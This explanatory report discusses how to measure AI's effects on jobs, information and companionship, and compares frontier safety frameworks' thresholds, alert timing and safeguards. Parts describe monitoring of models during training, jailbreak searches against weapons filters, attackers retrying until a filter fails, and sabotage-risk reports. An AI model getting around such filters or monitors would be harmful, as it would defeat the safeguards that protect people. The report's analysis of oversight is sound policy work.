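Incidents can go unreported because a fraud victim never learns that a model wrote the message, or because a company wants to protect its reputation. If people notice 20% of incidents and report half of those, 1,000 incidents produce 100 reports. Raising the share noticed to 40% would double the reports, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. Ranking developers by reported incidents would therefore give them a reason to search less.

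The overlap between two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database contains 30% of the second one's cases (12 out of 40), so it may contain about 30% of all cases. If so, there have been about 200 incidents, and the two databases together have recorded 88 of them. This method assumes that the databases are independent. If both draw on the same news stories, they will overlap more than independent databases would, and the estimate will be too low.

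A year without a reported incident is stronger evidence that a model is safe when a dangerous model would be more likely to cause one. Suppose an observer initially gives a model a 50% chance of being dangerous and assumes that a safe model would cause no incidents. If a dangerous model has a 30% chance of causing a reported incident within a year, a year without one lowers the observer's estimate only to 41% (0.35/0.85). If better reporting raised the chance of a reported incident to 90%, a year without one would lower the estimate to 9%.

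## Effects on work, information and personal life

Investigators can often link an incident to a particular AI system. Changes in hiring, in what people read and hear, and in their friendships are much harder to trace, because they build up over years in which people switch between models and interest rates, laws and habits also change. Indicators of these changes respond slowly, and the main difficulty is estimating how much of each change AI caused.

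### Layoffs and unemployment

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Yet unemployment fell slightly, to 4.0%. The unemployment rate covers only people who have a job or are looking for one, and this group shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). A worker who lost a job to AI and then stopped looking would also no longer be counted in the rate.

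These totals don't identify a cause. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey quotes an economist who called the same jobs report "awesomely strong", reasoning that an economy near full employment has few people left to hire.

Counting the layoffs that companies attribute to AI is more direct. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 of them from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. For comparison, layoffs and discharges of all kinds totaled 1.6 million in September, according to official figures in *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (Newsroom America, 2026). The single-month figures below come from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counts announced cuts.

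| Layoffs attributed to AI | Number | Compared with 1.6 million layoffs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly average, May 2023 to October 2026 | 5,000 | 0.3% |
| May 2026, the record month | 38,579 | 2.4% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 0.08% |

The number of job cuts that companies attributed to AI fell by 97% between May and October, while models were improving. AI's real effect on jobs is unlikely to have shrunk that much in five months. A few large restructurings may explain the peak, and companies may also have changed the reasons they give for job cuts.

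The count of layoffs attributed to AI may be too low or too high. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and Goldman's own model put the net loss in AI-affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June, more than twice the monthly average for attributed layoffs. But the count may also include workers whose jobs were cut to pay for AI equipment that does none of their work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm has said that the money for those roles is going to AI either way. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, says the bank has not shown how it counts.

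AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished. Jobs in new occupations may be harder to count because, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*, standard statistics are poor at capturing work that new technologies create.

Total layoffs fell from 1.9 million in October 2025, as first reported in *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2025), to 1.567 million a year later (Carter, 2026, *Job Market*), so they show no wave of displacement. Vacancies rose in some of the fields that seem most vulnerable to AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports 162,000 more openings in finance and insurance in October than in September, and 108,000 more in professional and business services.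 But the overall hiring rate did not change, so employers had not yet turned the extra vacancies into extra jobs.

Layoffs are low now but may not stay low. Goldman found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, layoffs will stay low until a recession and then jump, and it will be hard to separate AI's effect from the recession's.

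### Jobs that employers never created

A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring rather than lay people off. Researchers look for this by comparing actual employment with the level it would have reached if its earlier trend had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report that makes this comparison, from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and the non-profit RAISE US. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, 1.5 million below the 33.4 million it would have reached if its growth from 2005 to 2019 had continued. RAISE US, which has a stake in the subject, funds retraining and counts Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its partners, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

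The estimated shortfall depends heavily on the trend line. Suppose white-collar employment was 30 million at the start of 2020. After seven years, it would reach 33.3 million with growth of 1.5% a year and 34.5 million with growth of 2%. If actual employment were 31.9 million, the shortfall would be 1.4 million jobs at the lower rate and 2.6 million at the higher. Earlier in 2026, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, Levanon, put the shortfall at twice the November figure. Different trend lines or definitions of white-collar work could account for much of that gap.

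AI may not explain the whole shortfall, because white-collar employment began to fall before many companies could have reorganised their work around AI. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) dates the peak to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) dates it to April 2023. The first article also lists higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. AI more plausibly explains why employment has not recovered since.

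White-collar sectors added an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month, a swing of 68,000. If Goldman's estimate of AI's effect, 11,000 jobs a month, covers roughly the same jobs, AI accounts for about a sixth of the change.

The evidence on entry-level hiring is mixed. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. Kentucky Chamber Bottom Line's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said they had increased entry-level hiring in 2025 and 13% said they had cut it. These are percentages of employers, not jobs, so total entry-level hiring could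 still have fallen. For example, if 46 firms each hired one more beginner and 13 firms each hired ten fewer, the total would fall by 84.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

National totals combine AI's effect with everything else that affects the economy. Economists try to isolate AI's effect by comparing occupations that are highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones. They measure exposure either by asking experts which tasks AI could do or by looking at what people use it for. They then calculate how much each group changed after AI arrived and subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

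| Occupations | Job growth per year before AI | Job growth per year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly exposed | 2.0% | 0.5% | −1.5 points |
| Less exposed | 1.5% | 1.0% | −0.5 points |
| Estimated effect of AI | | | −1.0 points |

The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown. It would also remove AI's own effect if AI reduced hiring by the same amount in both groups. The method relies on the assumption that, without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Higher interest rates could break that assumption by hurting software companies more than hospitals, and the estimate of AI's effect would then wrongly include the difference. People who lose exposed jobs may also move into less exposed ones, which raises growth in the comparison group and makes AI's effect look larger than it is.

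Faisal reports that an August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found employment about 19% below its expected level among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. The concentration among beginners fits the idea that AI takes over routine junior tasks first. But it would also fit an ordinary hiring slowdown, because employers who stop recruiting but keep their existing staff mainly affect young people who are looking for work.

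In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo found no detectable effect of AI on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do to measure exposure to AI. But they found that growth in real wages (pay after inflation) fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023. They estimated the loss at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. They conclude that companies are gaining from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

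The wage result needs caution because the pattern of losses does not seem to match where businesses use AI most. The decline was 24.3% for service workers and 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect on top earners, but business use of AI is highest in computing and publishing, according to Goldman's tracker. Low-paid workers also had unusually large raises during the labour shortage after the pandemic, so part of the later slowdown could be the end of that surge.

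The two findings on employment can both be right. If people aged 22 to 25 are 8% of an occupation and their employment falls by 19%, total employment in the occupation falls by only 1.5%, a drop that could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of whole occupations. A government that watched only the totals would overlook a serious problem for one age group.

### Machine-made text and music

The most common indicator of AI's effect on information is the share of new material that is AI-generated. The data are unusually good for music, because streaming services receive every track and record every play. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026), the streaming service Deezer reports receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks make up only 1–3% of streams.

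Generated tracks get few streams for their number partly because they compete with decades of older music. They also cost very little to make, so people can upload thousands that nobody wants. Deezer's own safeguards also lower their share of streams, because the company labels these tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. The same tracks might be streamed more on a service without such rules.

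Even the 1–3% share of streams overstates how much people listen to AI-generated tracks. In 2025 up to 85% of streams of these tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, typically played by automated accounts to collect royalties. If that rate still held, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks would be about 0.15–0.45% of all streams. The upload figure is therefore a poor measure of what people listen to, though it is a fair measure of how much material a service has to screen and how attractive the fraud is.

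Text is harder to measure because nobody receives all of it, and researchers have to sample web pages and run a detector on them. The detector makes mistakes, as the judges in cheating tests do, and rearranging the formula for those judges' errors corrects the result:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of machine text caught − false-alarm rate)

A flat line on a chart of pages flagged as machine-written can hide a rise in their true share if detection gets worse. Suppose a detector catches 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 39% of new pages, the true machine-written share is (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 40%. If newer models write more naturally and the detector now catches only 70% of machine-written pages, the same 39% implies a true share of 52%. A simple detector of GPT-2's output did worse on larger versions of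 the model. It can also be unclear which pages to count as machine-written, because a journalist may write an article and have a model shorten it.

Counts of web pages also exclude the answers chatbots give in private conversations, which may be the machine-made text people read most attentively. The persuasion experiments found that such conversations can change opinions, whereas readers often ignored the articles from the Iranian influence campaign. A better indicator would be the share of reading and listening time people spend on machine-made material, together with tests of whether it leaves them with true or false beliefs.

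### Companionship and dependence

People also use models for company. AISI found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. A larger Gallup study covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. According to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

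These figures measure whether people have ever done something, not whether they depend on it. Someone who tried a companion app once counts the same as someone who talks to one for five hours a day. Measuring dependence would require asking people how often they use the companion, whether they have tried and failed to cut down, and whether it takes time from sleep, school or friends.

About 93% of the young people in the Gallup study had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if all of the other 7% used AI companions, they would make up 7 of every 33 companion users, so at least 79% of companion users have such a friendship. AI has not replaced friends altogether for most of them, though the study cannot rule out that they see those friends less than they used to.

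People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. AI could be making them lonelier, for example by taking time they would have spent with other people. But lonely people may be more likely to look for an AI companion, or something else, such as illness or a move to a new town, may lead to both.

AI companion use and loneliness can be strongly linked even if AI has no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and that half of them try an AI companion, as do a quarter of the others. Then 46% of those who try one are lonely, compared with 22% of those who don't.

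| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use an AI companion | 150 | 175 | 46% |
| Do not | 150 | 525 | 22% |

Users of AI companions are more than twice as likely to be lonely, only because lonely people were more likely to start using them. A single survey could also fail to show a benefit, because users would still be lonelier than everyone else if companions comforted them only a little.

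To find out whether using an AI companion increases loneliness or lonely people are more likely to use one, researchers can survey the same people several times and check whether loneliness rises after they start. However, an event such as a breakup could both increase loneliness and prompt someone to start using a companion. A randomised trial addresses this problem by assigning companion use by chance, and AISI lists trials that measure emotional dependence among its methods. But trials usually last weeks, while dependence may take years to form, and researchers cannot ethically encourage heavy use by teenagers whom they expect it to harm.

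### Which changes would signal rising risk

A change is a stronger warning when the other explanations predict something different.

| Area | Ambiguous change | Stronger sign of rising risk |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Companies attribute more cuts to AI | Layoffs rise in exposed occupations only, while output there keeps growing |
| Hiring | Employers advertise fewer entry-level jobs | Young people's employment falls most where AI use grows most, in countries with different interest rates |
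| Information | People upload more machine-made material | Genuine audiences for it grow, and they hold more false beliefs afterwards |
| Personal life | More people try an AI companion | The same people see their friends less after they start, or try to stop and fail |

Growing output matters in the first row because a company in trouble cuts both staff and production, while one that has automated work can cut staff and produce more. Axios reported in February that white-collar sectors already had growing output and shrinking employment. AI could explain this, but so could companies cutting staff they had not needed since the pandemic. The layoff rate was low in autumn 2026, so the full pattern in the first row has not appeared.

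### Whether slow indicators come too late

Labour statistics arrive too late to help a developer decide whether to release a model. Edlich and Slok's data ended in 2025, and their paper appeared in July 2026. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can complete would have grown almost fourfold between those dates. By the time an effect is clear, the models that contributed to it may be out of use, and nobody can say how much each one contributed. The first figures can also be wrong. For example, revisions removed 78,000 jobs from the September and October totals.

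Many useful decisions do not depend on knowing which model was responsible. Deezer can label AI-generated music regardless of which program made it. A government can pay for retraining or strengthen unemployment insurance without dividing the blame among developers, and RAISE US is starting pilot programmes with four states. A developer that learns how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship can test how its next model responds to a lonely user, or restrict some features for minors, before releasing it.

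This reply is convincing for harms that grow slowly and that people can still reverse. It is weaker for a sudden change, such as a recession in which many companies automate at once, because retraining takes years and a policy that starts only when the layoffs do will come too late for the first people affected. It is also weak for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Some faster measurements can give earlier warning. Lichtenberg reports that 25.0% of American workplaces used AI in the latest Census Bureau survey, 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted in the same survey six months earlier. The survey doesn't measure harm, but it can help a government decide where to look for job losses first.

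A survey series is useful only if its questions stay the same. The Census Bureau broadened its AI question in November 2025 to cover use in any business function, so earlier results are no longer directly comparable. Surveys on AI companionship risk starting too late, because one that begins after most teenagers have tried an AI companion will have no earlier level of loneliness for comparison.

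## Setting thresholds that trigger action

A government may act in response to job figures and surveys, but no rule obliges anyone to act when a figure reaches a particular level. For a few sudden and severe dangers, AI companies have written such rules for themselves. In a safety framework, a company describes a dangerous ability in advance and sets out what it will do if a model reaches it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

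### From a described harm to an instruction

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a severe harm as one that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for risks of severe harm that are also plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could do using the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement in this group. Lost entry-level jobs and dependence on AI companions would probably fail the last condition, because they build up slowly and people can often reverse them.

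The capability threshold describes what a model must be able to do to make the harm more likely. OpenAI has two levels. A model at "High" makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and one at "Critical" opens an unprecedented route.

No company can test a weapons threshold directly, because it would have to watch a novice make a weapon. Evaluators instead use substitutes such as exam questions, written protocols and uplift trials, and their choice can determine whether a model appears to cross the threshold. Models available in 2025 clearly helped non-experts write a virology protocol, but gave novices no clear benefit in a physical laboratory. OpenAI relies on quick tests that it can repeat for every release, and periodically checks them against slower, more thorough studies.

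A company may also set a lower threshold as an alert. Google DeepMind added these alert thresholds in some domains in April 2026 and calls them Tracked Capability Levels. Under *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger proportionate assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant, before the model reaches a "Critical Capability Level".

At the High level for biology, the framework requires OpenAI to have security controls against theft. It also requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases the model outside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

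Someone has to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. At both companies, the people who make the final decision also run the business, which a delay would hurt.

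### Three frameworks on biological and chemical weapons

Biology and chemistry are the best domain for comparing the three leading companies, because Anthropic's current list of thresholds has no separate entry for cyberattacks. The table gives each company's threshold for helping people who lack expert skills or large resources. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, as METR quotes it.

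| Framework | Whom the model would help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Not stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
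| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional severe harm with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A world without generative AI |

The baseline in the last column determines how much of the increase in risk a test captures. A fixed baseline captures the whole increase, while a comparison with another recent model, as in the trial of Reflection's Beam, leaves out any risk that the other model already adds. Beam could have easily crossed OpenAI's High threshold and still shown no uplift in that trial. But fixed baselines become harder to test against as they age. Ordinary search engines now give AI-written answers, so evaluators would have to work hard to limit a comparison group to the tools of 2021.

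The companies also describe a higher level. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches it when the model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat once connected to laboratory equipment.

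The two companies differ more in what they promise to do at that level. OpenAI promises to stop development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to extend its existing protections, such as filters on dangerous requests, to more kinds of use, and to share the most worrying routes to a weapon with policymakers. Anthropic recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry, which would probably require protecting models at about the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It says it cannot commit to following that recommendation on its own.

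This split between a company plan and an industry recommendation dates from February 2026 and is the largest loosening in the three frameworks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had earlier committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

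Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast the technology advances. This argument is serious when rivals are only months behind, but every leading company can use it at the same time, each citing the others as its reason to continue. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring the board and the trust to approve any decision that depends heavily on comparing its risks with those of competitors.

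Anthropic has tightened its reporting and now publishes an assessment of the total risk from its models every three to six months. It must seek outside review if an assessment covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025 when it stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). By contrast, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework included harmful manipulation. OpenAI's practice has since become stricter than its written framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automatic monitoring during training and testing, which the company now requires whenever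 its stronger models use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company considers its existing framework a poor fit for the systems it is now building.

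Google DeepMind's two main changes in 2026 both made its framework stricter. It added the new alert levels and raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. Anthropic had loosened its main security standard in May 2025 by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous numbers of people were more likely to gain access by bypassing its filters.

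### How early an alert has to come

Developers test models at intervals, and a model can pass a threshold between two tests. If a measure doubles every D months and the tests are T months apart, it can grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) in between. To be sure of a warning, a developer would need

alert level = threshold / 2^(T/D)

None of the three companies uses this rule, but it shows roughly how large the margin might need to be. Suppose a developer considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and tests every 6 months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon can grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. The alert level should therefore be about 12.6 hours. If it were 20 hours, a model could score 19 hours without triggering the alert, and its successor could score 60 hours in the next test.

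| Months between tests | Alert level if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Alert level if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 hours | 33 hours |
| 3 | 30 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 | 22 hours | 13 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours | 4 hours |

These levels are still too high because they leave no time to prepare. If building the safeguards takes 3 months, the developer has to allow for 9 months of growth, and the alert level falls to 7 hours. The true horizon could also be 2.3 times as long as the measured one because human working times are uncertain, and allowing for that lowers the alert level to about 3 hours.

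If the measurements proved accurate, such an alert would go off more than a year before models reached 40 hours. The developer would pay for safeguards long before it needed them, and staff might stop taking alerts seriously. Testing monthly instead of every 6 months would raise the alert level from 3 hours to 8, so more frequent testing can replace part of the margin.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but abilities tend to jump when a new model arrives. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' success rate on hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. An alert at 50% would have given no advance warning of a threshold at 75%, because the November result would have crossed both. OpenAI decided to plan as though each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. This removes the need for an alert, but it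 means preparing safeguards that some models may not need.

A developer can also schedule tests by progress instead of by date. In October 2024 Anthropic decided to run a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, or after six months of other improvements. In an example elsewhere in its policy, effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, and 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. A fourfold increase would take 7.6 months at the normal rate and 3.8 months at the doubled one, so the tests would become more frequent as progress accelerated.

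A developer using a calendar schedule has to forecast the doubling time, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting contests, made some of the largest errors, as did the public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had been more optimistic about progress than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and they reached 94% by September.

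Such an error can eliminate a safety margin. With a threshold of 40 hours, a developer who tested twice a year and expected the horizon to double every 7 months would set the alert at 22 hours. If the horizon actually doubled every 3.6 months, a model just below the alert could be followed at the next test by one with a horizon of 70 hours.

Todd's review covers one short period, and revenue and mathematics scores are not measures of danger. Some people also overestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the time-horizon forecast that Cotra abandoned in February as far too low turned out to be close to METR's November figure. But underestimating growth is worse here than overestimating it, because underestimating leads to a missed warning and overestimating leads to early preparation. It is therefore safer to base the margin on the fastest recent growth than on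 the average expert's forecast. Using METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time, 89 days, the alert for six-monthly tests would be just below 10 hours.

### Matching safeguards to the risk

How dangerous a model is also depends on how well its safeguards work. Risk managers use key risk indicators as proxies for the level of risk and key control indicators as proxies for the strength of the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* pairs the two. When the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding one, and a company that cannot achieve this should pause development or release.

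To work out the corresponding level, a company first needs a risk tolerance, the greatest probability of a given harm that it will accept. For misuse, a simple version of the calculation is

share of attackers who may get past the safeguards = tolerated risk per year / (attackers per year × added chance of success)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to use a model to build a biological weapon, and that unrestricted access raises each group's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Without safeguards, the model adds a risk of about 2% a year. If the company tolerates 0.01%, only 0.5% of the groups can get through, so the safeguards must stop 99.5% of them. A stronger model that doubled the added chance of success would need safeguards that stop 99.75%.

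Stopping 99.5% of attackers is much harder than blocking 99.5% of requests, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of getting past the filter, a group that made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and a method that works once may work every time until the company fixes it. A control indicator should therefore measure how long determined attackers need to find a way through.

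Anthropic has a measure close to this. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system that looks for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. The goal was to match the combined findings of hundreds of outsiders whom the company rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Anthropic compared the two on its biological weapons filters and announced in October that it had met the goal. The result is evidence of how thoroughly the company searches, not of how strong the filters are, because a better search finds more weaknesses in the same filter. The effort the system needs to find each new jailbreak would be a better control indicator.

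OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards hardly mention how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, found similar gaps across the industry. SaferAI graded twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

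| Part of risk management | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
| Treating them | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Setting thresholds is in the second row, where companies can learn least from one another. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and without one nobody can calculate how strong the safeguards must be. Most companies also promise little monitoring of factors outside the model, so in practice their frameworks depend on measurements of the model alone and would require no action if attackers became better at using it.

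The grades are based on what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, using criteria based on a proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks. But the finding that risk tolerances are missing does not depend on fine judgements about scoring, and it is the most serious one for anyone who wants thresholds to determine what a company does.

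### Fixed numbers or judgement

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified tests in advance and set a sixfold buffer, meant to ensure that a model that passed the tests was still well short of a threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these fairly exact rules with a general duty to argue that its models were far enough from the thresholds. It explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early, and that the best tests change too often for a board to approve each one. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that the company had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques.

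The argument for fixed numbers is that companies have an incentive to play down danger. People at a company who weigh all the evidence know that a finding of danger may delay a product they have spent a year building. A number chosen beforehand makes it harder for them to explain a result away, and outsiders can see if the company later changes it. SaferAI's researchers found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes their decisions hard to predict.

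The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI encourages precise thresholds. It calls for companies to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's law may encourage vague thresholds, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and violations are easier to prove when the framework is precise.

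Numerical thresholds also require judgement. METR's estimate was too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic had reached its acceleration threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. An exact threshold can also trigger action too late. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for instance in four weeks, sustained for several months. After three months at that pace, the company would have gone through three generations. OpenAI therefore adds an earlier sign, an AI agent that does research better than any human, but deciding whether an agent meets that description also requires judgement.

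The burden of proof can matter more than the number chosen as a threshold. Suppose a company's threshold were a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory. In the trial with 153 novices, those with models were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the company had to act only once a trial had shown a doubling, it would not need safeguards. If it had to act unless a trial had ruled out a doubling, it would need them, because the interval includes 2.

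For sudden and irreversible harms, the second rule is better, since inconclusive trials are common and a mistake can kill many people. The rule becomes more demanding as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI research, but said that this conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required such a report only above the threshold.

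A company can also use fixed thresholds and expert judgement for separate purposes. A score above a fixed level could automatically lead to more testing, an outside review and a delay. The company's experts could impose restrictions earlier, but they could lift restrictions only by publishing their reasons. The harm from a poor test would be an unnecessary review, and nobody could quietly ignore the result of a good test as long as someone outside the company could see the score.

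## Who monitors, and what access they have

A developer has the most access to its own models. It can examine unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, and logs of what its agents and customers do. Outsiders have less access, and how much they have varies. They rely on what the developer shares, what the law requires it to report, or what any customer can learn by using the product.

| Monitor | What it can see | When | What it may publish |
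|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own models and records, but little about its rivals' | From the start of training | What it chooses, above a legal minimum |
| Evaluator working with a developer | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Usually around release, sometimes during internal use | Its conclusions, plus the private evidence that the developer clears |
| Evaluator working alone | Public products and open-weight models | After release | Anything it finds |
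| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers share, sometimes with safeguards off | Often before release | Many of its results |
| US agencies under the June 2026 order | Closed models that developers volunteer | Up to 30 days before selected partners get them | Very little, because the tests are classified |
| Regulators in California and the EU | Reports that the law requires | At fixed points and after incidents | Mostly summaries |

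### What governments were asked to build

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor AI. Governments would set the objectives and keep the main data and tools in-house, while universities and companies would do some of the work under contract. Clark was already at Anthropic, so the proposal came partly from inside the industry.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test AI products already on sale, with no more access than an ordinary customer has. That suited the face-recognition systems of the time, but it leaves out models that can do harm before anyone sells them, such as the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Government testers now seek the privileged access that Whittlestone and Clark ruled out.

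Parts of the plan now exist. Britain and the United States have testing bodies, and the US Census Bureau surveys businesses' use of AI. The EU and California collect incident reports, but only for serious events, so these fall short of the national record of harms that the paper proposed.

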